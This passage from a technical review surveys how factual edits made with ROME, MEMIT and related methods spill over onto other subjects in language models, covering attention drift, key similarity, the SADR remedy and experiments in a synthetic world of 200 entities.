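The average difference in probability between the true and the new object is harder to explain by copying. In the unedited GPT-J, putting the statement first increased the true object's lead from 7 to 11 percentage points, perhaps because the statement makes it clearer what kind of word should follow. After a ROME edit, putting the statement first moved the true object from 5 points ahead to 12 points behind. After a MEMIT edit, it went from 7 points ahead to 2 behind, but after constrained fine-tuning its lead grew slightly, from 7 to 9.

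NKL accounts for copying differently, by comparing both models on the same prompt, so copying that is equally strong in both has no effect on it. Adding the statement multiplied NKL on GPT-J by about 5 for ROME and 11 for MEMIT, but only by 1.6 for constrained fine-tuning. These ratios are more informative than the published values, which are too small to fit the formula. ROME's value with the statement is 0.000018, which would mean that the edit changed no word's probability by more than about 0.3 percentage points on average. The calculation probably averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing, which would make the real divergence about 0.9.

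CounterFact+ therefore reverses the ranking of editors on GPT-J. MEMIT had the best neighbourhood score without the statement, but constrained fine-tuning has the best score with it. Constrained fine-tuning may do better partly because it makes weaker edits, as its low paraphrase scores in the 2022 comparison suggest.

### How the edited subject affects the next answer

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, trace the failure to attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and at the last position in the prompt each head computes a weighted sum over the tokens so far:

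output = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Here uₜ is a vector computed from token t, and the attention weights aₜ add up to 1. To complete the prompt "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in" correctly, the heads at the final "in" need to draw on the Louvre's tokens. A ROME edit to the Eiffel Tower changes the vector at "Tower", and some heads then give that token too much weight. Its vector carries "New York" into the answer about the Louvre. Wang and colleagues call this attention drift.

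As an invented example, suppose "Paris" leads "New York" by 4 points in raw score, and the vector at "Tower" would raise the score of "New York" by 20 points if an attention head gave that vector all of its weight. With a weight of 0.1, "New York" gains 2 points and "Paris" stays ahead. With a weight of 0.3, "New York" gains 6 points and overtakes "Paris".

Wang and colleagues measured the failure with a test they call Distract Neighborhood, which puts the edited statement before a neighbour prompt, as CounterFact+ does. They took 1,683 facts from CounterFact and a second set of counterfactual edits, and used GPT-4 to filter out neighbours related to the edited subject. On GPT-J, the true object was more probable on 62.0% of prompts before a ROME edit and on 30.4% after it. Without the statement, the same edits reduced the share only from 82.4% to 80.3%.

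With the statement in front, the inserted object had an average probability of 24.9% after ROME's edits, compared with 10.5% for the true object. The unedited model gave the true object 13.8%, so the true object's probability fell by only about 3 points. The true object therefore usually became less likely than the inserted one because the inserted object's probability rose sharply.

The text the model generates shows the same effect. One edit changes the position GPT-J gives for the footballer Vicente Engonga from midfielder to goaltender. Given a prompt that said Engonga was a goaltender, the unedited model described another footballer, Radoslaw Kaluzny, as "the coach of the team". The edited model called him "the former goaltender of the Kamloops Blazers", an ice hockey team.

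#### Substituting and restoring attention

To locate the cause, Wang and colleagues stored the edited model's internal outputs and inserted them into the unedited model, six layers at a time. The whole edit lowered the true object's probability by 5.26 points. Inserting attention outputs at the last position in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points, and inserting feed-forward outputs near the edited layer lowered it by up to 4.59. The edit had changed only a feed-forward matrix in layer 5, so the attention outputs in later layers changed only because their input had changed.

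The inserted object was more probable in prompts where the edit had changed attention to the edited subject's last token more. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for changes in attention to other tokens. The distance between the subject's vectors before and after the edit had almost no correlation with the inserted object's probability (0.01). A correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation between prompts, and it doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

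The patching experiment is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues ran the unedited model on each prompt, stored its attention weights, and used them in place of the edited model's own in ten consecutive layers. With the best choice of layers, the true object's probability rose by 28.6% and the inserted object's fell by 54.0%, both in relative terms. Applying these changes to the averages above would raise the true object from 10.5% to 13.5%, close to the unedited model's 13.8%, and lower the inserted object from 24.9% to 11.5%. Some of that 11.5% is presumably ordinary copying. Restoring only the attention from the last position to the edited subject's last token had nearly the same effect.

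#### Why the edit attracts attention

ROME searches for a vector that makes the new object probable after the subject's name. The vector can do this by attracting more attention to itself, which ROME's objective does not penalise. In an experiment with 100 edits to a GPT-2 model, Wang and colleagues prevented the search from exploiting changes in attention weights. About half of the edits still gave the new object a probability above 95%. For these facts, the Distract Neighborhood score was 40.3, compared with 16.0 after ordinary ROME edits and 56.0 before editing. For the other half, the score also improved, but the share of successful edits fell from 98.4% to 71.4%. Some facts therefore seem hard to insert without drawing extra attention to the subject.

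*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) independently supports this account. It describes models edited with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or its negation, then tested with both "is" and "is not". The edited models answered "English" in all four cases and gave little attention to words other than the subject and the new object. These tests concern only Darrieux, but a model that answers "English" after her name almost regardless of the surrounding words may well do the same when the next sentence is about Montesquieu.

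### SADR, a limit on attention drift

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), which adds a penalty to the search for the new value. The penalty applies only to heads that give the edited subject's last token more attention weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. It grows with the divergence between each such head's attention weights before and after the edit. Restricting only these heads improved both edit success and specificity compared with restricting all heads.

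The table gives Distract Neighborhood scores (DNS) and paraphrase scores, all in percent.

| Model | Editor | DNS, unedited | DNS, edited | DNS with SADR | Paraphrase score | Paraphrase score with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 62.0 | 30.4 | 49.4 | 99.6 | 96.4 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 62.0 | 38.0 | 47.4 | 95.5 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 64.3 | 52.2 | 58.5 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 64.3 | 30.6 | 45.6 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
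| GPT-NeoX 20B | ROME | 58.3 | 8.8 | 35.0 | 98.8 | 96.1 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | MEMIT | 58.3 | 16.2 | 18.5 | 90.5 | 89.2 |

For ROME on GPT-J, SADR recovers 19 of the 32 points lost. In a run on all 21,919 CounterFact records, it similarly raised the score from 29.4 to 48.6. SADR does little for MEMIT on GPT-NeoX, the largest model tested. Results on GPT-NeoX also suggest that larger models don't avoid the problem. ROME did worse on this 20-billion-parameter model than on either of the smaller models in the table, although Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw tentative signs of improvement with size in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

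SADR lowers paraphrase scores by about three points or less, but it lowers the underlying probabilities much more. When Wang and colleagues added SADR to ROME on GPT-J, the new object's average probability on reworded prompts fell from 76.9% to 53.7%. The new object usually remains more probable than the old one. SADR also increased the time for a ROME edit on GPT-J from 7.8 to 9.65 seconds.

### When the prompt doesn't mention the edited subject

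Attention drift can change an answer about another subject even when that subject's key doesn't overlap with the edited subject's key. Suppose Darrieux is the edited subject and Montesquieu's key has an interference ratio of 0 with hers. A prompt that names only Montesquieu should then give the old answer. But if Darrieux's name comes first, her new value is present at an earlier token, and attention can carry it into the answer about him. A better key covariance matrix can't prevent this, because the edit has to change Darrieux's value to work.

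In Wang and colleagues' test on GPT-J, by contrast, MEND reduced the neighbourhood score from 82.4 to 11.8 even when the prompt didn't mention the edited subject. When the statement came before the prompt, the score was 5.4. Adding the restriction on attention raised these scores only to 11.9 and 7.4, as one would expect if most of MEND's effect on other subjects doesn't depend on attention to the edited subject.

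ROME's edits affect neighbours much less when the subject is absent. Without the statement, they lower scores by 2 points on GPT-J, 5 on Llama 3 8B and 8 on GPT-NeoX. *But is it really in Rome?* reports a similar pattern. After an edit moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there only when the prompt named it. When the prompt started from Rome, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and when the prompt was about Paris, it still placed the tower there.

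### Does moving the Eiffel Tower move the Louvre?

No published result appears to show how editing a fact about the Eiffel Tower affects a model's answer about the Louvre when the prompt doesn't mention the tower. Wang and colleagues use this pair to explain their neighbourhood test, moving the tower to New York, but they report only averages over all their facts. In their illustration of an edited GPT-J placing the Pyramids in New York, the prompt mentions the tower.

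A Swedish project is studying nearly the same question. Mehrdad Farahani of Chalmers University of Technology and collaborators at KTH plan to use the editing method ROME to move the Eiffel Tower to Berlin in a language model, then test what the model answers about the Louvre (*Investigating the Impact of Factual Editing in Language Models*, NAISS, 2026). NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, also listed the project in 2024, and the project's current allocation of computing time runs until April 2027. Neither description gives results, and both describe the effect on related facts as unclear.

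Some changes in answers about other landmarks may not be errors. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) gives human raters an example in which an edit puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A passage that then puts the Champ de Mars, the park beside the tower, in Rome "near the Eiffel Tower" counts as consistent with the edit. The example passages are illustrations for raters, so they aren't evidence of what an edited model writes. Moving the park could be a reasonable consequence of moving the tower, but the Louvre is some distance from the tower, so the edit gives no such reason to move it.

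Some indirect evidence suggests that such an edit has little effect on other landmarks. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) used MEMIT to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome in Gemma 2 2B. In a separate test of 20 CounterFact edits, they measured how well an approximation of the model's feed-forward layers, trained before the edit, still described the edited model. The stricter of their two scores fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but neither score changed appreciably on neighbour prompts. The edits therefore seem to have left most of the processing of neighbours intact, though these scores don't show whether any answer changed.

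A test based on longer text would also have to separate the edit's effect from chance, because a model that samples its words can continue the same prompt in different ways. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* by treating each sampled word as the one with the highest sum of raw score and random noise, then using the same noise for the original and the edited model. Any difference between the two texts must then come from the edit. Their experiments include a MEMIT edit that moves the Louvre to Rome in GPT-2 XL, and they found considerable side effects from common methods of changing a model.

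No one has published a direct test, so the best guide is the average result for neighbours. Single ROME or MEMIT edits lower GPT-J's neighbourhood score by only a few points, so after one edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the model would probably still place the Louvre in Paris if the prompt didn't mention the tower. However, that average covers thousands of unrelated pairs, and two famous Paris landmarks may overlap more than most.

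## Similar names and related meanings: iPhone 16 and iPhone 11, cheese and cheddar

Editing a fact about one iPhone can change a model's answer about another, even when the question doesn't mention the edited phone. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B to say that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, then asked who released the iPhone 11. The model credited "Elon Musk's company, Tesla" after an edit with MEMIT-Merge and "Tesla CEO Elon Musk" after an edit with RoSE.

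MEMIT-Merge and RoSE are both variants of MEMIT. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) explains that MEMIT derives the key from the subject, so two new facts about one subject share a key but need different values. The MEMIT-Merge editor avoids this conflict by finding a single value that serves all the new facts. When there is only one new fact, as in the iPhone test, it should behave much like ordinary MEMIT. RoSE also finds one value per subject, but it uses several phrasings of each fact and replaces the key covariance matrix with the identity matrix.

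The inserted fact doesn't mention Tesla, so the model must have made that connection itself. The edit seems to have made the model associate the iPhone 11 with Musk, not just with a fixed string of words.

Liu and colleagues chose this pair as a hard case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. In another example, they edited several facts about Imo State, in Nigeria, and then asked the model where the Free State of Bavaria is. With both editors, the model still placed Bavaria in the south of Germany. The two names share the word "State", but they have different last tokens and refer to places with little in common.

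### How similar the keys are

Liu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between keys, which is 1 if two keys point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The table gives their results and one from *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), which compared the keys for two facts about the same subject.

| Keys compared | Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts about one subject | GPT-J | close to 1 |
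| One fact in different phrasings | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| One fact in different phrasings | Llama 3.1 8B | above 0.84 |
| iPhone 11 and iPhone 16 | Qwen2.5-7B | around 0.5 |
| Different subjects, on average | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 |
| Different subjects, on average | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.04 |

The keys for iPhone 16 and iPhone 11 are much closer together than the keys for two ordinary subjects, but clearly further apart than the keys for two phrasings of the same fact. Model size doesn't seem to explain the low average similarity between different subjects' keys, because the average was also near zero in Qwen2.5-14B.

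Liu and colleagues' other example of close subjects is the presidents George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush. They say the similarity for such pairs rises to around 0.5, but they don't discuss the presidents separately. They report no edits to facts about either man, so it is unknown whether a new fact about the father would change the model's answers about the son.

These similarities give a rough estimate of how much of an edit another subject receives. If the identity matrix takes the place of the key covariance matrix, the interference ratio becomes

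ratio = k\*ᵀk / k\*ᵀk\* = cosine similarity × (length of k / length of k\*)

If the two keys have the same length, the ratio is their cosine similarity. An average subject in Qwen2.5-7B would then receive about 4% of the change to the iPhone 16's value, and the iPhone 11 would receive about 50%.

Half of the change may be enough to alter an answer. Suppose that before the edit, Apple's raw score is L points higher than Musk's for both phones, and that after it Musk leads by M points for the iPhone 16. The edit has shifted the difference by L + M points. If another phone receives a share r of the change, and the effect is proportional to that share, Musk overtakes Apple there when

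r(L + M) > L, which means r > L / (L + M)

If the edit puts Musk as far ahead as he was behind, M equals L and the threshold is 0.5. A stronger edit with M = 3L lowers the threshold to 0.25. For a subject that receives only 4% of the change, M would have to be more than 24 times L. A strong edit can therefore change the answer for a subject with a similarity of 0.5, but a similarity of 0.04 is far too low.

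This estimate leaves out several things. MEMIT-Merge uses the real covariance matrix, which can make the interference ratio much larger or smaller than the cosine similarity. The identity-matrix assumption holds for RoSE, but the two phones' keys may differ in length. Both editors also change layers 4 to 8, and the keys in the later layers may move closer together or further apart as the edit proceeds. The 0.04 figure is also an average, and some pairs of subjects must be well above it.

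### Names with the same ending

Every token enters the model as an embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Two names that end in the same token therefore start with the same vector at that token, which is where ROME and MEMIT take the key. The vectors at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" and "Sears Tower", for example, become more different as attention adds information about "Eiffel" or "Sears". So keys from early layers should depend more on the last token than keys from later layers do.

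This effect is most extreme in measurements at layer 0, the first layer. Hu and colleagues took 128 facts from CounterFact and used the real covariance matrix to calculate the interference ratio for every pair of subjects. They list the 20 highest ratios for each of four models. The table shows some of these pairs. Where a pair isn't on a model's list, the table gives the lowest ratio on that list as an upper limit.

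| Edited subject | Other subject | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Mayakovsky | Vladimir Bukovsky | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Patrick Rambaud | Pierre Trabaud | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mac OS X 10.1 | Windows 8.1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Ilya Nikolaevich Ulyanov | Nikolay Nekrasov | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Windows 2000 | Windows Vista | 0.68 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |
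| Nokia N70 | Nokia N80 | 0.61 | at most 0.35 | at most 0.07 |

Hu and colleagues take the high ratios to mean that the facts are closely related. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky were both native speakers of Russian, for example, and Mac OS X 10.1 and Windows 8.1 are both operating systems. The researchers predict that if an edit at this layer made the model answer that Mayakovsky was a native speaker of French, the model would give the same answer for Bukovsky.

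For GPT-J, a shared last token is a better explanation. Windows 2000 and Windows Vista have a ratio of at most 0.07, even though they are both Microsoft products and so more closely related than Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. In every pair with a ratio of 1.00, the two names end in the same letters, digits or word. The next highest ratio on the list is 0.13.

GPT-J's design explains this gap. In each layer, the feed-forward part runs alongside attention instead of after it, and the model doesn't add a token's position to its embedding. The key at layer 0 therefore depends only on the token. If two names end in the same token, their keys are identical and the ratio is exactly 1, whatever the names mean. Changing Mayakovsky's value at this layer would affect every name that ends in the same token, including names of people with no connection to Russia.

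The pair with a ratio of 0.13 is Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000, a sports car. Both names end in "2000", but GPT-J's vocabulary has different tokens for a number after a space and a number after a letter. The same difference probably explains the ratio of 0.12 for Final Fantasy X and the Honda CBX.

In the GPT-2 models, attention runs before the feed-forward part even in layer 0, so the preceding words can already affect the key. The ratio of 0.68 for Windows 2000 and Windows Vista in GPT-2 Small may come from the shared word "Windows". Their related meanings could also contribute, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

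Editing methods usually change later layers, such as layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, where attention has had more chances to separate names with the same ending. Hu and colleagues found high ratios in other layers too, but for different pairs of subjects. They also found that ratios cluster less tightly around zero in later layers than in early ones, and more tightly in larger models. Subjects therefore still overlap in later layers, but the last token alone no longer determines the overlap.

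The two iPhones also show that names can have similar keys without sharing a last token. Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so "iPhone 16" ends in "6" and "iPhone 11" ends in "1". A digit means little by itself, so the similarity of 0.5 presumably comes from information that attention has brought in from "iPhone" and the first digit. The two Bushes, by contrast, share a last word and differ only in the initials before it.

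### How much the preceding words change a key

In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how stable a subject's key is when the text around it changes. For 100 CounterFact records, they compared the subject's key in Llama 2 before and after a change to the prompt. They measured similarity with a normalised version of the overlap in the interference ratio, which takes the covariance matrix into account and equals 1 when the key doesn't change.

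Adding 512 tokens of unrelated text reduced the similarity to between 0.2 and 0.9, even though the name and its last token stayed the same. Rephrasing the name, as in "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia", usually reduced it to less than 0.4. Shuffling the name's tokens, for example by putting the "ia" of "Slovenia" first, usually did too. Some of these similarities were no higher than those for random keys.

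The test with added text is the clearest evidence that preceding words matter, because shuffling or rephrasing a name often changes its last token too. Liu and colleagues found higher similarities across phrasings, 0.88 to 0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B, but this doesn't contradict the test, because they used shorter prompts and ordinary cosine similarity, which gives no extra weight to rare directions.

These changes in the key affect how well an edit works. Yan and colleagues edited 400 facts in Llama 2 7B and measured how often the new object was the model's top answer after they changed the prompt. The table gives percentages, and the ranges cover two sets of test prompts.

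| Editor | Original prompt | Rephrased name | Shuffled name | Long text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 61–63 | 13–14 | 90 |
| MEMIT | 99 | 73 | 30–32 | 92–94 |

An edit can therefore fail when a prompt uses another name for the edited subject, and still change the answer about a different subject. A perfect key would be close to every way of naming the edited subject and far from everything else. Yan and colleagues derive both requirements from the algebra of ROME and argue that the models' own keys meet neither.

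### Related subjects with no word in common

Yan and colleagues looked for overlap between subjects with different names by searching about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys close to those of CounterFact subjects. They excluded passages that contained the same subject token, so a shared name shouldn't explain the matches. The closest match for the basketball player Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe", presumably Kobe Bryant, another basketball player.

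Other matches followed a similar pattern. The closest passage for the BMW Z3 ended in "The Toyota Celica", another car, and the one for Emmitt Smith, an American football player, ended with a list of baseball players. East China Normal University had a looser match, a passage about the location of a place in a Chinese county.

Yan and colleagues connect these results to distributional semantics, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Sentences about Jordan and Bryant mention many of the same things, such as points and championships, so a model trained to predict text is likely to represent the two men similarly.

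These matches aren't enough to work out how much an edit to one subject would change answers about another. The score for Jordan and "Kobe" is about 3,899, but this is only the numerator of the interference ratio. Calculating the ratio also requires the score for Jordan's key with itself. The examples are also the closest matches in a very large text collection, so most related subjects will match less closely. Yan and colleagues argue that an edit to Jordan would affect answers about Kobe, but they don't report making one.

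No published experiment appears to separate the effects of a shared last token and a related meaning at the layers that editors change. Nobody seems to have measured the keys of the Eiffel Tower and the Sears Tower either. Even if they were similar, the cause would be unclear, since both names end in "Tower" and both structures are tall landmarks. A controlled test would also need a Paris landmark whose name ends differently, such as the Arc de Triomphe, and something unrelated whose name ends the same way, such as Stephen King's novel series *The Dark Tower*.

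### The Phillips curve and the Laffer curve

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives more examples of edits that affect a related subject, an effect they call over-spreading. They tested editing on 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, mainly using AlphaEdit. In one example, an edit about the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, changed the model's answers about the Laffer curve, which relates tax rates to tax revenue.

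They list three other examples. Editing a fact about general relativity changed the year the model gave for special relativity, editing one about DNA changed the year it gave for the discovery of RNA, and editing one about the US Declaration of Independence changed the year it gave for the Constitution. The two curves share a last word, as do the two theories of relativity. DNA and RNA have similar spellings, while the Declaration and the Constitution are related only in meaning. If all four examples are typical, a shared ending can't be the only cause.

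However, each example is a single line and doesn't include the model's answers before and after the edit or any measurement of the keys. It is also unclear how much editing preceded each error. Luo and colleagues used between 1 and 10,000 training samples about one fact, and 10,000 samples could do far more damage than a single edit.

Their overall figures are also hard to interpret. They attribute 35% of the observed editing failures to over-spreading, compared with 15% for unlearning, which tries to remove a fact instead of replacing it. But the six failure rates for editing add up to 130%, so either some failures are counted in more than one category or the percentages are of different totals.

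A separate measure of over-spreading is 1 minus the model's accuracy on indirect questions, such as which key scientists' discovery of DNA's structure influenced modern genetics. A model that couldn't answer this before the edit would count as showing over-spreading afterwards, even if the edit didn't change its answer. The examples are therefore more useful as ideas for a controlled test than as evidence of how often over-spreading occurs.

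### Cheese, cheddar and fromage

The blogger who studied the Eiffel Tower edit in 2022 also used ROME to test whether an edit changes a concept or only a word. The blogger edited GPT-2 to replace cow's milk with cow's poop as the source of cheese. If the edit had changed the concept, it should also have changed the model's answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, but that answer stayed the same. GPT-2 treats the first token of a text differently from later ones, so the blogger tried again with other text in front of the word, and the answer still didn't change.

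After some edits to the origin of "cheese", the model also gave the new origin for particular cheeses, such as cheddar, feta or gouda. None of these names ends like "cheese", so a shared ending can't explain the changed answers.

The blogger then edited each word separately and measured the effect on all of them. The results form a grid, with edited words as rows and tested words as columns. Each cell shows the change in the log-probability of "milk" (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives this word). When "cheese" was both the edited and the tested word, the log-probability fell by 8.13. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, "milk" became about 3,400 times less likely.

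The log-probability of "milk" fell for every word tested, whichever word the blogger edited, and the new answer became more likely for nearly all of them. The "cheese" edit didn't make the new answer more likely than "milk" for the other cheeses, though it sometimes did with other editing prompts.

The edit to "cheddar" had the largest effect on other words, and it changed the log-probability of "milk" more for "cheese" than for "cheddar". One possible explanation is that the interference ratio can be greater than 1. Suppose the key for cheddar is (1, 0), the key for cheese is (2, 1), and the covariance matrix is the identity. Editing cheddar then gives cheese a ratio of 2/1 = 2, whereas editing cheese gives cheddar a ratio of only 2/5 = 0.4. Another possibility is that "milk" was more likely after "cheese" before the edit, so its log-probability could fall further. The blogger didn't measure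 the keys, so the cause is unknown.

An edit about cheese could reasonably change the model's answer about cheddar, since a new origin for all cheese would apply to cheddar. But a new fact about feta doesn't imply anything about gouda, and a new fact about cheddar shouldn't change the answer about cheese in general. The edits had effects in all these directions, and the largest came from editing a particular cheese rather than the general word. The changes don't seem to depend on what the new fact implies.

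The blogger warns that the results varied with the editing prompt and the test prompt, and that understanding them would take more tests. Weaker edits sometimes changed the log-probability of "milk" for "cheese" by much less than 8.13. The size of any one effect and the exact ranking of the cheeses are therefore unreliable.

### A word, a concept or a nearby vector?

If an edit acted on a word, it would affect prompts that contain the word but not prompts that use a synonym. The result for "fromage" fits this, and so does another of the blogger's tests, in which an edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model still answered "French" when the prompt identified her by one of her films instead of her name.

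*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* proposes a strict version of this idea, in which the edit ties the last subject token, "Darrieux", directly to "English". Consistent with this, edited models did much worse when asked whether the new statement was true or false than when asked to complete it. But these tests change the question while keeping the same name, so they can't show whether an edited model would also say that someone else called Darrieux is a native English speaker.

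The changed answers for cheddar and the other cheeses are harder to explain if an edit acts only on a word. An edit to the concept of cheese would explain them, but it should also have changed the answers for "fromage", and an edit to the concept of feta shouldn't have affected gouda.

The blogger concludes that ROME probably changes whatever lies close to the edited subject in the model's internal space. This fits all of these cases and agrees with the algebra. GPT-2 learned mainly from English text, where "cheddar" and "cheese" occur in similar contexts and "fromage" is rare, so the keys for "cheddar" and "cheese" may well be closer to each other than to the key for "fromage". In GPT-J's layer 0, being close means ending in the same token. In later layers, it can also reflect the preceding words and what the model has learned about the subject.

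The explanation is only useful if someone measures the keys, because otherwise any subject whose answers change can be called close after the fact. Two studies partly check it with edits that interfere with each other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* made two edits to GPT-J with MEMIT and tested whether the first still worked after the second. The first edit failed significantly more often when both edits were about the same subject, which gave them nearly identical keys, than when they were about different subjects. *MEMIT-Merge* found that edits in a batch succeeded less often when their keys were closer together.

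These results link similar keys to changed answers, but much of the evidence comes from facts about a single subject, which have almost the same key. Keys for different subjects usually have a similarity near 0. There are only isolated examples of pairs in between, such as the two iPhones, so it isn't known how similar two keys must be before an edit to one subject usually changes the answer about the other.

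## An artificial world of 200 entities: what a shared relation does on its own

In natural language, two subjects that share a relation usually have other things in common. The Louvre and the Musée d'Orsay both have a location, but they are also both art museums in Paris. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, avoided this overlap by training small language models on invented facts. When they edited a fact about one subject in these models, the answer to the same question about another subject almost never changed.

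### How the artificial world works

The world has 200 entities and 50 relations, and each fact links two entities by one relation. Every entity and relation has five names, each a single token, so a fact is a three-token sentence with a subject, a relation and an object. The models have the GPT-2 architecture with 6, 12 or 24 layers. After training on 20% of the possible sentences, they completed at least 99% of all possible sentences correctly, so they had learned which names belong to the same entity or relation.

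The facts come from two kinds of graph. In the random graph, every pair of entities is equally likely to be linked. In the power-law graph, a few entities have many links and most have few, which is closer to the real world.

No token appears in two names, so two subjects can't share a surname or a last word. The links don't follow any theme, so subjects with the same relation should have little else in common. The prompt contains only a subject and a relation, so the model can't attend to an earlier mention of the edited subject. The researchers also know every fact the model has learned, because the training text contains nothing else. With a model trained on web text, they could only test a sample of its facts and guess at the rest.

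Each edit used ROME to give one subject a new object for one relation. Takahashi and colleagues then tested facts about other subjects with the same relation, and facts about the edited subject with other relations. CounterFact's neighbours share the edited subject's original object, but the other subjects here could have a different one, as the British Museum does when the edited subject is the Louvre.

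### Preserved answers and update magnitudes

The table shows how often the model kept its original answer, in percent, and the average update magnitude, which measures how much the edit changes the layer's output for a fact. The last column is the magnitude for other subjects divided by the magnitude for the edited subject.

| Graph and layers | Answers kept, other subjects with the same relation | Answers kept, edited subject's other facts | Magnitude, other subjects | Magnitude, edited subject | Ratio |
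|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 6 | 99.96 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 19.2 | 0.20 |
| Random, 12 | 99.75 | 39.6 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 0.63 |
| Random, 24 | 99.05 | 35.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 0.77 |
| Power-law, 6 | 99.86 | 47.6 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 0.48 |
| Power-law, 12 | 99.93 | 24.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 0.66 |
| Power-law, 24 | 99.80 | 16.5 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 0.80 |

Answers about other subjects stayed the same in at least 99% of cases in every model, and the edits may not account for the rest. The 24-layer model on the random graph scored 99.05% after editing, but its accuracy on all facts was also 99.05% before editing.

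Weak edits can't explain this result. The new object became the model's top answer in at least 95% of edits, and the model kept its answers about the edited subject's other facts in only 17% to 57% of cases. In the 6-layer model on the random graph, 95% of edits also carried over to another name for the relation, yet the model still kept 99.96% of its answers about other subjects.

The test would also have detected a change to a third answer, which the neighbourhood score can miss. Such changes were common among the edited subject's other facts. In the 12-layer model on the power-law graph, the original object stayed more probable than the new one for 82% of these facts, but it remained the top answer for only 25%. The top answer was therefore neither object for at least 57% of them.

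The update magnitudes make the result harder to interpret. ROME's change to the weight matrix can be written as σuvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and σ is a number. For a key k, the edit adds the vector u to the layer's output, multiplied by

m = σvᵀk

This number m is the update magnitude. If k comes from the subject's token, dividing another subject's m by the edited subject's m gives the interference ratio. In the 6-layer model on the random graph, the average m for other subjects was a fifth of the average for the edited subject. In the 24-layer model on the power-law graph, the fraction was four fifths, but 99.8% of answers about other subjects stayed the same, compared with 17% of answers about the edited subject.

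Takahashi and colleagues don't state which token they took the key from. The model processes the subject's token before the relation, so the relation can't affect the key there. At the relation's token, the keys for two subjects may be similar because the relation is the same. The edited matrix acts on both tokens, but ROME computes the change for the subject's token. If the published magnitudes come from the relation's token, the difference between subjects could be much larger at the subject's token, which matters most for the edit.

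The study also doesn't report the size of the effect on facts that share neither the subject nor the relation. If that effect were about as large as the effect on facts that share the relation, the update would be affecting all subjects to a similar degree, and the shared relation would not be the cause.

### How an answer can survive the update

Some overlap between keys is normal, even in a model that recalls every fact. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove this for a simple memory that stores N facts in one matrix. Each subject has a random key and each object has a random output vector, all of length 1 with d entries. The matrix is the sum of the outer products of all the key-output pairs, and the memory answers with the object that has the highest score.

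The correct object gets a score of about 1 from its own pair. Every other pair adds a random amount of around 1/d to an object's score, and these amounts partly cancel, so their sum is around √N/d. With 10,000 facts and d = 500, that is 100/500 = 0.2. The correct object normally has the highest score, although the memory holds 20 times as many facts as it could if no keys overlapped. Nichani and colleagues show that the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to d² if each subject has its own object.

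Such a memory can tolerate small disturbances, but four fifths of a ROME edit isn't small. The choice of new object may help explain why the answers didn't change. The object was a newly introduced entity, presumably never a correct answer in training, so the model would have learned to give it a very low score. Suppose the original object leads the new one by 20 points for every subject, and the edit puts the new object 2 points ahead for the edited subject. By the threshold worked out for the two iPhones, another subject's answer then changes only if that subject receives more than 20/22, or 91%, of the change, so a share of 80% isn't enough to change it. If the original lead were only 4 points, as it might be for Paris over Rome, the threshold would be 4/6, or 67%, and the same share would change the answer.

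The other subject also keeps its original value, with its share of the change added, so later layers may still be able to read the correct object from it, even when the share is large. For the edited subject, v\* replaces the old value, so the information behind its other facts is lost unless the search for v\* happened to preserve it. This would explain why so many answers about those facts changed to a third entity, but it is an inference from ROME's formula, and nobody has tested it in these models.

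### Facts about popular entities

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, had already used the same graphs to study deletion. They used ROME to replace an object with a special "deleted" entity, then measured accuracy on all facts. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.05 to 0.09 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 1.13 points in the worst case. On the power-law graph, edits to entities with more links did more damage.

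These side effects, which the paper calls catastrophic, may hardly involve other subjects. With 200 entities and five names each, an average name is the subject of 0.1% of all sentences. If an edit changes most answers for the edited name and almost nothing else, accuracy should fall by a little less than 0.1 points, which is close to the measured average. An entity with many links is the subject of more facts, so editing it would lower overall accuracy more even if no other subject were affected.

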